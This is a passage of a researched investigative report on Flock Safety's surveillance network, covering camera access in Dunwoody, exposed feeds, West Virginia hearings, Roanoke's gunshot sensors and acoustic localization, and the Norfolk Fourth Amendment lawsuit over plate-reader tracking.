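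Flock confirmed the access but objected to the title of Hunyar's post, *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* A spokesperson said Dunwoody was "one city in our demo partner program" and that participating cities had authorized selected employees to show new products. Engineers could also enter a customer's account, with permission, to fix problems. Flock called the claims of inappropriate conduct false and complained that people online were calling its employees predators.

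The logs are consistent with Flock's explanation but can't confirm it, because they record who opened a camera and when, but not why. *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*, published by Have I Been Flocked?, cites an entry from September 30, 2025, when a business development executive viewed only the camera in the gymnastics room. That is an odd choice for a sales demonstration, but the entry alone doesn't prove anything worse than poor judgment.

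Flock's FAQ page is harder to defend. The company used it to tell customers that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage" while its salespeople were accessing Dunwoody's footage.

### Whose permission?

The community center owned its cameras and had shared them with the police for a narrow purpose. According to an activist report reposted on Diggita, a Dunwoody police major asked for access in September 2024. When the center asked how the police would use the cameras, he said access was "solely for real-time critical incident response".

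The center had allowed access to its cameras only in emergencies, so the city could let Flock use the city's own cameras in a sales demonstration but had no right to include the center's. Flock may be right that the city authorized its employees, but the center's members still have good reason to feel misled. If the police never told Flock about the limit, they deserve much of the blame, though Flock's employees could see that they were looking at a children's gymnastics room.

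The limit was evidently only a promise, since the software let salespeople open the cameras on an ordinary day. Encryption doesn't help here either, because it keeps out people without access, and these employees had it.

Flock agreed to stop using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations. It said it would train employees to hold demonstrations elsewhere only in "more public locations, like retail parking lots". The company argues that it has to test its products in the real world. That may be true of testing, but a sales demonstration would work just as well with recorded footage of actors.

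Flock also pointed out that residents knew about the access only because its system keeps logs and the public can request them. Columbia Gorge News reported that Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, has defended the company in similar terms. As in many of the stalking cases, though, an outsider had to read the logs. The demonstrations in Dunwoody stopped because Hunyar published what he found.

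The city stayed with Flock. In February 2026 the council unanimously deferred a contract for Flock's 911 dispatch software after a viral video showed how easily outsiders could reach live feeds from the company's cameras, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026). The council deferred the contract again in March, then approved it for one year at $15,000. Ban the Cams' *Dunwoody City Council approves twice-delayed Flock contract* (2026) says the city won two concessions: Flock may not train its AI models on Dunwoody's data, and it must alert the city to security breaches. Neither concession directly addresses employees' access to cameras.

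### Cameras open to the internet

For a time, people outside Flock and the police could also watch video from some of its cameras. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that anyone who found the links could view live feeds from the company's Condor video cameras, which can turn and zoom. The number of exposed cameras is usually given as at least 60. A reporter confirmed the problem by standing in front of two of them in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on the livestream. One of the people who discovered the feeds filmed himself in front of several more on a bike path near Atlanta.

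A stranger with access to a live feed like this can see who is alone on a path at that moment. This danger differs from that of a leak of old plate records, and a shorter retention period would not reduce it.

### Questions in West Virginia

State lawmakers in West Virginia asked Flock about its security on August 9, 2026. Many of their constituents were upset about the cameras. Huntington had just approved a five-year, $2.1 million contract for more than 40 plate readers, along with video cameras and gunshot detectors. All but one speaker at the ten-hour council meeting before the approval opposed the contract.

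Douglas and Schulz, in *Lawmakers Appear Skeptical In Surveillance Camera Discussion*, describe an exchange between Tristan Leavitt, a Republican delegate and former congressional investigator, and Kevin Kane, Flock's director of government affairs. Kane said the people behind YouTube videos about hacking Flock had never reached its database. When Leavitt asked about video footage, Kane conceded that a bug had let them reach some "for a very limited number of cameras for a very brief period". He said he knew of no other breaches. Leavitt then brought up the 60 exposed cameras, and Kane said he wasn't familiar with the incident.

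Kane's distinction between the database and the video feeds matters because copying the database would do far more damage than watching a few dozen cameras. Sixty cameras are also only 0.05% of the 120,000 Flock says it has, but 60 is just the number that outsiders happened to find. Kane should have known about a widely read report that was eight months old. He did tell the committee that Flock had hired a new chief security officer and enlarged its security team.

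Some of Kane's other answers were weaker. *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions* (Culvyhouse, 2026) reports that Leavitt asked for the basis of Flock's claim that it reads plates with 99% accuracy, and Kane referred to investigations "based on surveys and things like that with customers". A customer survey can't establish the accuracy rate, because police rarely learn about a misread plate unless it sets off an alert. Leavitt asked whether the figure came from surveys rather than the machines' performance, and Kane didn't answer.

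Kane also told the committee that police solve about 2,800 crimes a day with Flock, Adams reports in *W.Va. lawmakers question Flock Safety*. That is just over a million a year, so he was almost certainly presenting the company's survey-based estimate of investigations aided as a count of solved crimes.

Kayla Young, a Democratic delegate, asked what would stop police in one state from searching another state's cameras for a purpose the second state bans. Kane mentioned search filters and the kind of attestation that some officers had ignored in Illinois.

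The committee's members sent Flock written questions on August 14 and more in September. On October 5, four Republicans on the committee threatened a subpoena and refused to meet privately with Flock until it answered in full. The Intelligencer's *W.Va. Lawmakers, Flock Safety Representatives Spar Over Information Requests* (2026) reports that Flock considered itself cooperative and willing to talk.

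Haley appeared by video on November 9 with Matt Fanto, who directs product security and privacy. He said he was confident that Kane had been honest and was "puzzled" by the lawmakers' tone. *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that when Young asked how many customers Flock had in the state, Haley first said "a relatively small number", then that he didn't know, and finally that it was around 10 or 11. He couldn't give even a range for the number of cameras they had, but promised to find out. His answers look more like poor preparation than concealment, but lawmakers had first complained about vague answers three months earlier.

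### How many devices?

Flock's national camera count is also in dispute. On September 23, 2026, cybersecurity researcher Joshua Michael published a map of about 300,000 Flock devices. They include more than 170,000 cameras, about 50,000 more than Flock says it has. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited the map at a Senate hearing.

Michael says the locations came from Flock. According to Smalley, he found in November 2025 that the company's website exposed an access token, a kind of digital key, that let him retrieve the data without logging in. The map uses a copy he saved that December.

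His camera total is probably too high. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) examined the same data, counted 123,638 cameras in service, and found that the larger total includes devices Flock never built. This correction is believable because DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras and has no reason to make the network look small. It also counted 15,807 acoustic sensors, compared with 27,000 on the map.

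The figure of 300,000 is even less useful for measuring how much Flock records. It includes networking equipment and the processing units that accompany some cameras, so one installation can count more than once, according to Bot Mutiny's *Flock Surveillance Map by Researcher Shows About 300,000 Devices, Draws Takedown Bid* (2026).

The Intercept covered the map in *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* and visited six random locations in Arizona to look for cameras. Six visits are too few to tell which total is more accurate. If only 73% of the cameras on the map were in service, as the lower count roughly implies, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding a camera at all six locations.

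The way Michael got the data is more worrying than the total. If his account is accurate, anyone who noticed the token could have downloaded the location of every device in Flock's records. Although the data did not include plate scans and many of the cameras stand in plain view beside public roads, it was internal to Flock and was available around the same time as the open video feeds.

A company claiming to act for Flock filed a trademark complaint to have the map taken down. Michael says he also received a letter threatening a lawsuit, and that Flock emailed its customers calling him a malicious actor and saying it had notified law enforcement. Flock didn't respond to Smalley's request for comment. It could have answered the map more convincingly by publishing the number of working devices of each type.

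### From plates to people

Flock keeps expanding what its system can record and search. 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says Its ALPRs Don't Do Video* cites company posts announcing that a free software update would bring live video to all of Flock's license-plate readers by the end of 2025, although Langley has said the readers don't do video. Text messages that Hunyar obtained show that Dunwoody's police turned the feature on. A council that approved still pictures of license plates could therefore end up with video cameras on the same poles without paying for new equipment or holding another vote.

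A plate scan doesn't include the driver's name, but Nova links scans to people by combining them with public records and commercially available personal data. Police can then follow a particular person without a warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called Nova a "dystopian panopticon". Some police departments were already using it in an early-access program when 404 Media first reported on it in May 2025. Flock had planned to add information from data breaches, often personal details stolen by hackers, but dropped the idea after the report.

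OS Investigate, an AI tool that Flock previously called Nightshift, is still in testing. Wired described it in August 2026 after finding some of its code and prompts on Flock login pages that anyone could open. The code listed tools for combining plate scans with arrest records and dispatch logs, and with commercial databases that hold Social Security numbers, phone numbers and relatives' names. One command, a "workup", produces a background check that includes a person's vehicles, police records and online accounts.

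Flock says a small group of police partners is testing OS Investigate and that it is still developing the product. A tool listed in leaked code may not work yet or may never reach customers. Langley has nevertheless promoted the product as a crime analyst that is "always awake, always watching out for you", and said investigators who try it get "addicted".

Many of the leaked prompts began with a pattern of behavior instead of a known car. One searched for anyone who had visited three or more stores within three days. This could help detectives find a shoplifting crew, but most of the results would be ordinary shoppers. Suppose a city's cameras record 100,000 cars over three days, 4% of them stop at three stores, and ten belong to thieves. The search would return 4,000 cars, at least 3,990 of which don't belong to thieves. An officer could then run a workup on any of the drivers.

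## Roanoke, Virginia: microphones on poles

On April 20, 2026, the city council of Roanoke, a city of about 100,000 people in western Virginia, voted 5–2 to let the police install 75 Flock audio sensors along its streets. Flock first sold these gunshot-detecting microphones as Raven and now calls them Audio Detection.

The police wanted 50 of the 75 gunshot detectors in Northwest Roanoke, where most residents are Black and where more than half of the city's non-fatal shootings in 2025 took place. Cardinal News' *Debate ensues as Roanoke considers Flock gunshot detectors* (2026) reports that Councilman Phazhon Nash called the police about gunshots several times while living in Northwest Roanoke, but usually couldn't say where they came from. Nash also said that some people in the area don't feel comfortable calling. Vice Mayor Terry McGuire voted no because he worried about police arriving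 "ready for a gun fight when it's just kids setting off firecrackers".

Shootings in Roanoke were already falling. The city had 55% fewer non-fatal shootings in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. If the sensors had been installed at the start of 2024, Flock could have credited them with that drop in its advertising.

The council also had less control than it thought, because it was voting only on permits to place the devices in the public right-of-way. Before the vote, Mayor Joe Cobb asked whether the city still had to sign a contract, and the city attorney said it did. The city had in fact signed one in November 2025, as she later told Cardinal News (*Installation of Flock Raven audio devices paused in Roanoke*, 2026).

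In June, Kat Vaughn noticed an unfamiliar device a couple of yards from her house. According to WSLS's *Roanoke homeowner says a Flock device was installed on her property* (2026), the police officer who came to look didn't recognize it either. After they photographed it from a ladder, he agreed that it was a gunshot sensor, but said installation wasn't due to start until July. Vaughn had received no notice, and her address wasn't on the list the council had approved. It is unclear whether the sensor stood on her land, because a public right-of-way often includes a strip of what looks like a front yard.

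Councilman Nick Hagen, who had also voted no, saw a resident's Reddit post about a sensor and raised the matter with the city, which stopped the installation. In WSLS's *Roanoke City halts installation of Raven Shot Detection cameras* (2026), Police Chief Scott Booth says the city wants its use of the tool to be "worthy of public trust". Officials first counted 16 sensors in unapproved places, then raised the number to 30 of the 41 installed.

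The city blamed data entry errors, such as "Grange Ave." for "Orange Ave." The list the council approved in April also contained wrong addresses, so some of the 30 sensors may have been where the police wanted them. But the council had never approved those locations, and the city did not confirm the 30 addresses, though Cardinal News asked four times.

On July 6 the council unanimously repealed the April ordinance. City Manager Valmarie Turner expected all 41 sensors to be down by the end of that week and said the rollout had "fueled distrust", according to Cardinal News' *After complaints and mistakes Roanoke City Council votes to discontinue gunshot audio* (2026). Two Republican state legislators, who had objected to the sensors before the mistakes became public, called the episode a "colossal administrative failure". The city had paid for the sensors with $57,000 from a federal grant and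 didn't know whether it could reuse any of the money. It kept its 26 plate readers and one video camera.

Two other cities had decided against the sensors earlier in the year. Martinsville, also in Virginia, installed them in 2025 and dropped them in early 2026. Police Captain Ben Peters told Cardinal News that the sensors had missed some gunshots and sometimes reacted to cars and trains, but had also helped officers reach shootings faster. The deciding factor was cost, because the grant had run out and the plate readers had produced more successes.

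Privacy was a larger concern in Lakewood, California. After months of comments from residents, the city dropped audio detection from a proposed one-year agreement with Flock. The City of Lakewood's *Council Recap* (2026) records that more than 40 people spoke on March 24 and that the council rejected even the reduced agreement, 3–2.

### From a gunshot to an alert

Flock's chief product officer explains in *How Flock's Audio Detection Works, and the Concerns We Hear Most* (Quintrell, 2026) that each sensor analyzes sound in rolling windows of about five seconds. A classifier on the device, which is software trained on example recordings to sort sounds into types, checks each window for gunfire or another sound on Flock's list, such as fireworks, a car crash or screeching tires. The sensor discards the audio if the classifier finds no match. Otherwise, the system saves and encrypts the clip,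 estimates where the sound came from, and sends an alert.

The location comes from timing. Sound travels slowly enough for one gunshot to reach different sensors at measurably different times, and the relation is simple:

difference in distance = speed of sound × difference in arrival time

At 20°C, sound travels at about 343 meters per second. If a gunshot reaches one sensor 0.2 seconds before another, it came from a point about 69 meters nearer to the first, since 343 × 0.2 = 68.6. Temperature changes this distance slightly. Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, who built a system to catch poachers, calculate the speed in meters per second as 331 plus 0.606 times the temperature in Celsius (*A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization*, 2026). At freezing point, a 0.2-second difference corresponds to 66 meters.

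Two sensors alone can't locate a shot. Suppose they are 400 meters apart and the shot was about 69 meters nearer to the first. If it came from the straight line between them, it was about 166 meters from the first sensor and 234 from the second. But many points on either side of that line also fit, and together they form a curve. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the shot came from a point where the two cross. The curves sometimes cross twice, so a fourth sensor may be needed to identify the right point.

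Echoes are a bigger problem in cities. If a sensor picks up only an echo from a building, 0.1 seconds late, the shot will seem 34 meters farther away than it was. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy of installing more sensors than are needed to calculate a location. Echoes delay the sound differently at each sensor, so the software looks for the largest group of arrival times that point to the same place.

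Calhoun and his co-authors worked for ShotSpotter, Flock's largest competitor in gunshot detection. They analyzed test shots from three guns at nine positions in Pittsburgh and located 96% of them to within 15 meters when at least six sensors contributed. The result is impressive, but the company was testing its own product in a city with unusually many sensors.

*When Technology Testifies* (Mazzone, 2025) describes a murder case in Springfield, Massachusetts, in which ShotSpotter's automatic report placed the five shots 200 to 300 yards from the victim's body. An employee then reprocessed the data by hand and changed the shots' location to the address where police had found the body, using a method he wouldn't disclose. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2025 because the other evidence was overwhelming.

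ShotSpotter's staff review each suspected gunshot before the police receive an alert. According to Quintrell, Flock leaves that review to the police or security staff who receive the alert, so officers depend more on the software being right. An alert can also list the vehicles that nearby plate readers recorded around the same time. If the software mistakes fireworks for gunfire, officers could get a list of drivers who were not near any crime.

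### False alarms and missed shots

A gunshot detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real shot, which engineers call a false negative. Accounts of the best-known test of Flock's sensors, in San Jose, California, have confused these two errors.

In San Jose's data for February 2023, police confirmed gunfire in 50% of the alerts and found that another 34% were wrong. Flock then recalibrated the sensors, and in July police confirmed 81% and found that 7% were wrong. The 34% and the 7% must be false alarms, though some accounts call them false negatives, because a missed shot produces no alert.

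The remaining alerts, 16% in February and 12% in July, were neither confirmed nor ruled out. Gunfire therefore caused between 50% and 66% of alerts in February and between 81% and 93% in July. Flock's claim of 90% accuracy falls within the July range, if "accuracy" means the share of alerts that are correct.

None of these percentages shows how many gunshots the sensors missed. That matters because if Flock recalibrated the classifier to require a higher confidence score before sending an alert, false alarms would fall but the sensors would miss more real gunfire.

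New York City's contract with ShotSpotter had the opposite weakness. The city comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* explains that the company had to score at least 90% on a formula that divides the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus missed shootings. Every alert counts as a success, even a false one. A system that sent 100 alerts and missed 25 shootings would score 80%. If it sent another 100 false alerts, its score would rise to 89%.

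ShotSpotter usually met the target outside Manhattan. But New York police answered 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed only 122 (13%) as shootings. They judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. The police department objects that evidence sometimes turns up later and that the main benefit is speed. The auditors found that officers reached the scene of an alert 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner, on average, than when someone called 911 about gunfire outdoors.

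The police in New York and San Jose probably had different standards for confirming a shot, so the 81% and the 13% don't show that Flock's sensors are six times better than ShotSpotter's. New York's police left 82% of their alerts unresolved, compared with 12% in San Jose. New York required evidence such as shell casings, video or a witness, and a bullet fired into the air from a moving car may leave none of these.

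The sensors are most useful when nobody calls 911. In Murfreesboro, Tennessee, police say an alert in June 2026 led them to three suspects in a drive-by shooting that no one had reported. The city council unanimously renewed its contract for Flock's sensors that month, with little controversy. The two-year contract costs $243,898, or about $24,000 a year for each of the five square miles the sensors cover.

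Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) told Nashville Scene that police can show cases where the technology helped but usually can't show "that there was no other way to solve it". His objection is weaker in the Murfreesboro case, because officers might otherwise have learned of the shooting much later or not at all.

McGuire's fear about firecrackers was realistic too. In Chicago in 2024, officers fired at an unarmed teenager while answering a ShotSpotter alert that had been triggered by fireworks.

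### Distress detection

In October 2025 Flock began offering early access to a feature that would detect "human distress" through its audio sensors. The online advertisement showed police receiving an alert for "screaming". EFF criticized the feature that month, and Flock then changed "screaming" to "distress" in the advertisement.

EFF warned that the feature might break state eavesdropping laws and said Flock had not explained how it worked. EFF later said the sensors could bring armed police to "every loud interaction happening on the street". People scream at parties, on playgrounds and during football games, so false alarms would probably have been common.

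Flock dropped the feature on July 10, 2026, four days after Roanoke's council voted to get rid of its sensors. Smalley notes in *Flock Safety kills acoustic system designed to detect 'human distress'* that the company announced the removal quietly, in Quintrell's blog post. Quintrell wrote that Flock had meant the feature to identify possible violence where other tools worked less well, that only a few customers had tried it, and that the company removed it after "careful consideration and community consultation". The post gives no results from the trial, so outsiders can't tell whether the feature worked.

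Quintrell cites the decision as evidence that Flock won't keep finding new uses for the microphones. EFF called it a win but drew the opposite lesson, that companies and police install equipment to fight the worst crimes and then add other uses without necessarily asking the public. EFF has the better argument, because Flock wanted to add scream detection to microphones that cities had already installed to detect gunshots, and companies can usually restore features they remove.

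In April, Deputy Chief Adam Puckett told Roanoke's council that the technology was trained to ignore human voices. That may have been true of the sensors Roanoke was getting, but Flock did not announce the end of its scream-detection trial until July.

### What the sensors keep

According to Quintrell, the sensors are always analyzing sound but not always recording it. Neither Flock nor its customers can open a live audio feed, and the software can't understand speech or identify a voice. A saved clip may include "a few incidental words" if someone is talking loudly enough near a gunshot or a crash. Flock deletes the clips after a retention period whose length the post doesn't specify.

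Flock also keeps "limited, pre-scheduled diagnostic samples" to improve the system. The sensors record these whether or not anything has happened, so Quintrell's statement elsewhere in the post that non-matching audio is "never recorded" is not strictly true. Roanoke's police had told the public in WSLS's *Roanoke City Council approves gunshot detection system* (2026) that the system was event-triggered. A council considering the sensors should ask how long the samples are, how often the sensors take them, and who can play them.

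Each false alarm adds a clip of whatever was happening nearby to the recordings Flock keeps. Flock uses such clips to correct its software. This should make later alerts more accurate, but it also gives the company a reason to keep recordings of events that weren't crimes.

An outside audit would be more convincing than a blog post, especially after Flock's misleading assurances about its employees' access to cameras. ShotSpotter commissioned one from the Policing Project at New York University's law school. *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.'s Gunshot Detection Technology* concluded that the risk of voice surveillance was "extremely low in practice". ShotSpotter adopted nearly all of the audit's recommendations, including storing less audio on the sensors and challenging subpoenas for it. The audit is reassuring about gunshot sensors in general, but it did not examine Flock's.

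### Recorded voices in court

Prosecutors have tried to use speech from gunshot sensors as evidence. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, ShotSpotter recorded a shouting argument in the street around the time of a fatal shooting. Privacy SOS reported that the recording would probably be used in the murder case against Jason Denison and another man, but according to EFF's *Gunshot detection*, the judge excluded it under the state's wiretap law. In the California case *People v. Johnson*, the court admitted a recording of voices from the same kind of sensor.

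Eavesdropping laws typically prohibit recording a private conversation without the consent of at least one person in it, according to *Electronic Frontier Foundation ShotSpotter is too susceptible to fraud abuse and eavesdropping*, an EFF article reposted by The Truth About Guns. Nobody talking near a pole has agreed to be recorded, so whether the recording is legal under these laws depends mainly on whether the conversation was private. Flock stresses that its clips capture words spoken in public. Hagen, who opposed Roanoke's sensors, accepted that people can't reasonably expect privacy when they talk in public. But EFF argues that two people talking quietly on a deserted street can often reasonably expect privacy.

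Under the Massachusetts law, it matters whether a recording is secret. The law's definition of interception, which the state's Supreme Judicial Court quoted in a case about a recorded interview, includes "to secretly hear, secretly record". A city there could argue that its sensors aren't secret if the council approved them at a public meeting and published their addresses. That argument would be harder to make about a sensor like the one outside Vaughn's house, which was missing from the published list and which a police officer needed a ladder to identify.

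## Norfolk, Virginia: is tracking by camera a search that needs a warrant?

Between February 19 and July 2, 2025, Flock cameras in Norfolk recorded Lee Schmidt's car 475 times. Schmidt, a Navy veteran who lives in the city, drives to places like the supermarket, his church and his daughter's high school. Over the same months the cameras recorded Crystal Arrington about 325 times. She is a healthcare worker from neighboring Portsmouth who often drives clients to appointments in Norfolk. Nobody suspected either of them of a crime. They are suing the city, arguing that its cameras violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. A federal judge ruled against them in January 2026, and they have appealed.

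### When watching becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable searches and seizures" and lets judges issue warrants only for "probable cause" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Probable cause roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If recording a car's movements counts as a search, police generally need a warrant. If it doesn't, the amendment does not apply, and they only have to follow state law and their department's rules.

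Under the test courts mostly use, from *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct a search when they intrude on something a person expects to keep private and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Reading a license plate clearly does not meet this test, because the law requires drivers to display the plate where anyone can read it. Flock made this argument in a statement quoted in WTKR's *Norfolk residents challenge Flock Safety camera program in federal court*. Schmidt and Arrington accept that police may photograph a plate.

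Opponents object to the record that builds up from many photographs. A neighbor who sees a car outside a clinic one time learns very little, but a few weeks of sightings can show where the driver works, worships and spends the night. Police once had to follow a car for weeks to get such a record, and they rarely did because it took so many officers.

### From a beeper to a plane

The Supreme Court first considered electronic tracking of a vehicle in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had hidden a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car that carried it. The Court ruled that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows his route to anyone who wants to look. It left open whether "dragnet type law enforcement practices" would be different.

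In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search because they had physically intruded on his property. Five of the nine justices wrote or joined separate opinions arguing that tracking a car for that long could invade the driver's privacy even if police never touched it.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this idea to phone location records. Police had obtained 12,898 location points for a robbery suspect from his phone companies, about 101 a day. The Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements" and that police generally need a warrant for such records. It stressed that the records revealed intimate details, cost little to obtain, and let police trace the past movements of people they had not suspected at the time.

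The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, applied *Carpenter* to aerial surveillance in 2021. Baltimore's police had hired planes to photograph about 90% of the city for roughly 12 hours a day, and kept the pictures for 45 days. People appeared only as dots, and the planes didn't fly at night. A narrow majority still ruled that using the pictures was a search, because police could work out who the dots were. Federal judges in Norfolk must follow this decision.

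### The Norfolk cases

Norfolk's police planned to rent 20 Flock cameras in 2022, but by January 2023 they had signed a five-year agreement for 172, at $2,500 per camera per year. In June 2024 a judge of the city's circuit court, a state trial court, ruled that police had needed a warrant to collect a robbery suspect's location with the cameras. The judge compared the network to a GPS tracker.

Virginia's Court of Appeals rejected that comparison in October 2025 in *Commonwealth v. Church*, another Norfolk prosecution. The court found the 172 cameras less intrusive than the cell towers in *Carpenter* or Baltimore's planes, even when the city kept the records for 30 days.

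The Institute for Justice had filed the federal lawsuit for Schmidt and Arrington a year earlier, on October 21, 2024. WHRO (2024), the local public radio station, reported that the surrounding region then had more than 450 of the cameras. The Institute for Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) called the city's network a "dragnet surveillance program". In February 2025 Judge Mark Davis allowed the case to proceed, according to the Institute for Justice's *Judge Rules Lawsuit Challenging Norfolk’s Use of Flock Cameras Can Proceed* (2025). He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

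Norfolk's police had never looked up either plaintiff's plate outside the lawsuit. Davis therefore let them challenge the recording and storage of their movements, which happens whenever they drive past a camera, but not officers' searches of the database. In most other cases about plate readers, the challenger is a criminal defendant whose car police did search for.

### How much the cameras record

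Norfolk's cameras stand in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, near freeway ramps and on the main roads into the city. *Opinion and Order* (2026), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, puts their number at 176, in a city with about 1,700 miles of road. Police can also search 43 Flock cameras that belong to others in the city. Soyfer and Frommer (2026) write in the plaintiffs' appeal brief, *Opening Brief of Appellants*, that the city's own cameras recorded 41 million passing vehicles in about a month in spring 2025.

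Police Chief Mark Talbot told the city council in 2023 that it would be "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance" without passing a camera. The plaintiffs hired a mathematician, Chad Higdon-Topaz, to measure this. He generated more than 15,000 representative trips from regional traffic data and found that 79% passed at least one of the city's cameras. He classed 55% as "reconstructible", meaning police could infer the part of the route between the first and last cameras.

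Because people repeat their trips, police have several chances to discover a habit. Higdon-Topaz calculated that for a driver with six regular trips, the probability of reconstructing at least one was 99.4%, and at least three, 77.9%. As a rough check, if each trip independently has a 55% chance of being reconstructible, the chance that at least one of the six is reconstructible is 1 − 0.45⁶, or about 99.2%. But a trip can count as reconstructible even if the cameras reveal only its middle, so these figures overstate how often police could learn where someone went.

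The plaintiffs' other expert, the crime analyst Andrew Wheeler, used the actual records to infer when Schmidt visited his supermarket. On a day when the cameras recorded Arrington 14 times, he could estimate when she had visited her father and how long she had stayed. He acknowledged that none of this was certain.

The city's expert, Valentin Estevez, emphasized the gaps between reads. In an average 21-day period, the cameras got complete reads of Schmidt's plate 3.2 times a day and Arrington's 2.1 times. On days with several reads, they averaged 45 to 50 minutes apart, and 3.5 miles apart for Schmidt and 2.5 for Arrington.

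Estevez had discarded about half of the raw data because the plate was missing or incomplete. Flock can also find cars by description, so his averages may be too low, but the plaintiffs' experts did not offer a corrected count. Both plaintiffs were among the 5% of drivers whose plates the cameras read most often, and the cameras record most people in Norfolk much less often.

### "Not today"

Davis ruled for the city on January 27, 2026, without a trial. He suggested that photographs nobody looks at can't reveal anyone's movements, which would have defeated a challenge to recording alone. But he did not rely on this point, and he also considered what police could learn by searching the database.

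The judge decided that police could not learn enough from Norfolk's cameras for the tracking to be a search that needs a warrant. The phone records in *Carpenter* contained 30 to 50 times as many location points per day as the camera records. To compare Norfolk's cameras with Baltimore's aerial photographs, he described covering each photograph with a sheet of black paper and punching 75 holes in it, so that only those spots were visible. A phone also goes with its owner into the home and the doctor's office, while a plate reader records a car only as it passes.

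Davis accepted that the cameras could sometimes reveal a route or link a driver to a particular church. But police can already put a camera on a pole outside a church without a warrant. He wrote that the earlier decisions were about the power to learn all such facts about a person, not just one.

Davis didn't say how many cameras would be too many. He wrote that a definitive answer was "elusive", but that the answer for Norfolk was "not today". Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) called the decision a "clear and definitive legal win" for the technology as departments responsibly use it today. It was clearly a win, but Davis did not regard it as definitive.

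### The arguments on appeal

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit in February. Their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer, argue that Davis applied too strict a test by asking whether the cameras record "the whole, or nearly the whole" of a person's movements. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit had distinguished short-term tracking from prolonged tracking that reveals intimate details "through habits and patterns". It also held that the planes' surveillance was a search even though the tracking had gaps every night, because police could fill them by inference.

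This argument is good because a record with large gaps can still expose a habit. Suppose a camera near a dialysis clinic records a car at 9 a.m. every Tuesday and Friday for three weeks. Those six records would strongly suggest that the driver is a patient there, even if the cameras missed all the car's other trips. Davis's comparison with a pole camera outside a church answers this only in part. A pole camera covers one place, and somebody has to pick the car out of the footage, while a Flock search retrieves sightings of a car from all 75 clusters at once.

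The city's reply about gaps is also strong. Once Baltimore's police had identified a dot, the pictures alone showed where that person went outdoors while the planes were flying. Norfolk's police would need doorbell videos, interviews or officers in unmarked cars to get anything similar. Davis reasoned that the more of this work police have to do, the less the cameras can be said to track anyone. Otherwise, almost any useful clue could count as a search.

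The plaintiffs also emphasize that police can search cameras belonging to others. During the test period, Flock cameras recorded Arrington at least 849 times across the region, compared with 324 times in Norfolk alone. The regional total averages about six sightings a day. It probably would not have persuaded Davis, who wrote that even five or ten a day would not be like an ankle monitor. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) describes a brief that the group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed in support of the plaintiffs. In it, the two groups warn of "sprawling, interconnected databases" that keep data for varying periods.

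Norfolk now deletes most scans after 21 days instead of 30 because of a 2025 state law. The shorter limit helps the city's legal argument, since it is less than the 28 days of tracking in *Jones* or the 45 days of pictures in Baltimore. But officers can download records and keep them longer, and the city does not believe the limit applies to downloads.

Soyfer and Frommer compare the database to the general warrants of the 18th century, which let officials search people without specific grounds for suspicion. Norfolk officers had run more than 230,000 searches before anyone in the department reviewed the logs in May 2025. One officer repeatedly gave "protestor identification" as the reason, and another typed "la la la la". Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), citing the Virginian-Pilot, also lists a search for a stolen pet. These examples are a good reason to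 want a judge involved, but they are weaker evidence that tracking by camera is legally a search, because officers' carelessness does not change how much the cameras record.

The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) asks the Fourth Circuit to recognize the program as a search and therefore "subject to constitutional scrutiny". The court could agree without requiring a warrant every time, since the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. The federal government sided with the city in the district court.

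### A new Supreme Court decision

On June 29, 2026, five months after Davis's ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained phone location records from Google to find out who had been nearby. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the main question was whether obtaining a few hours of such data counted as a search. The Court held that it did, even though police had obtained the information "for only a limited time", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

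*Chatrie* weakens one of Davis's main points. He relied heavily on how few records the cameras produced compared with the phone data in *Carpenter*, but a few hours of phone records would also contain far fewer points than *Carpenter*'s 127 days. *Chatrie* also reversed the Fourth Circuit, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), and that court is now considering the Norfolk appeal. But *Chatrie* was about phones, so it doesn't weaken Davis's point that phones follow people indoors while cars stay outside.

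Frommer, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the factors in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T". A federal judge in Oklahoma soon reached a similar conclusion.

### Judges disagree

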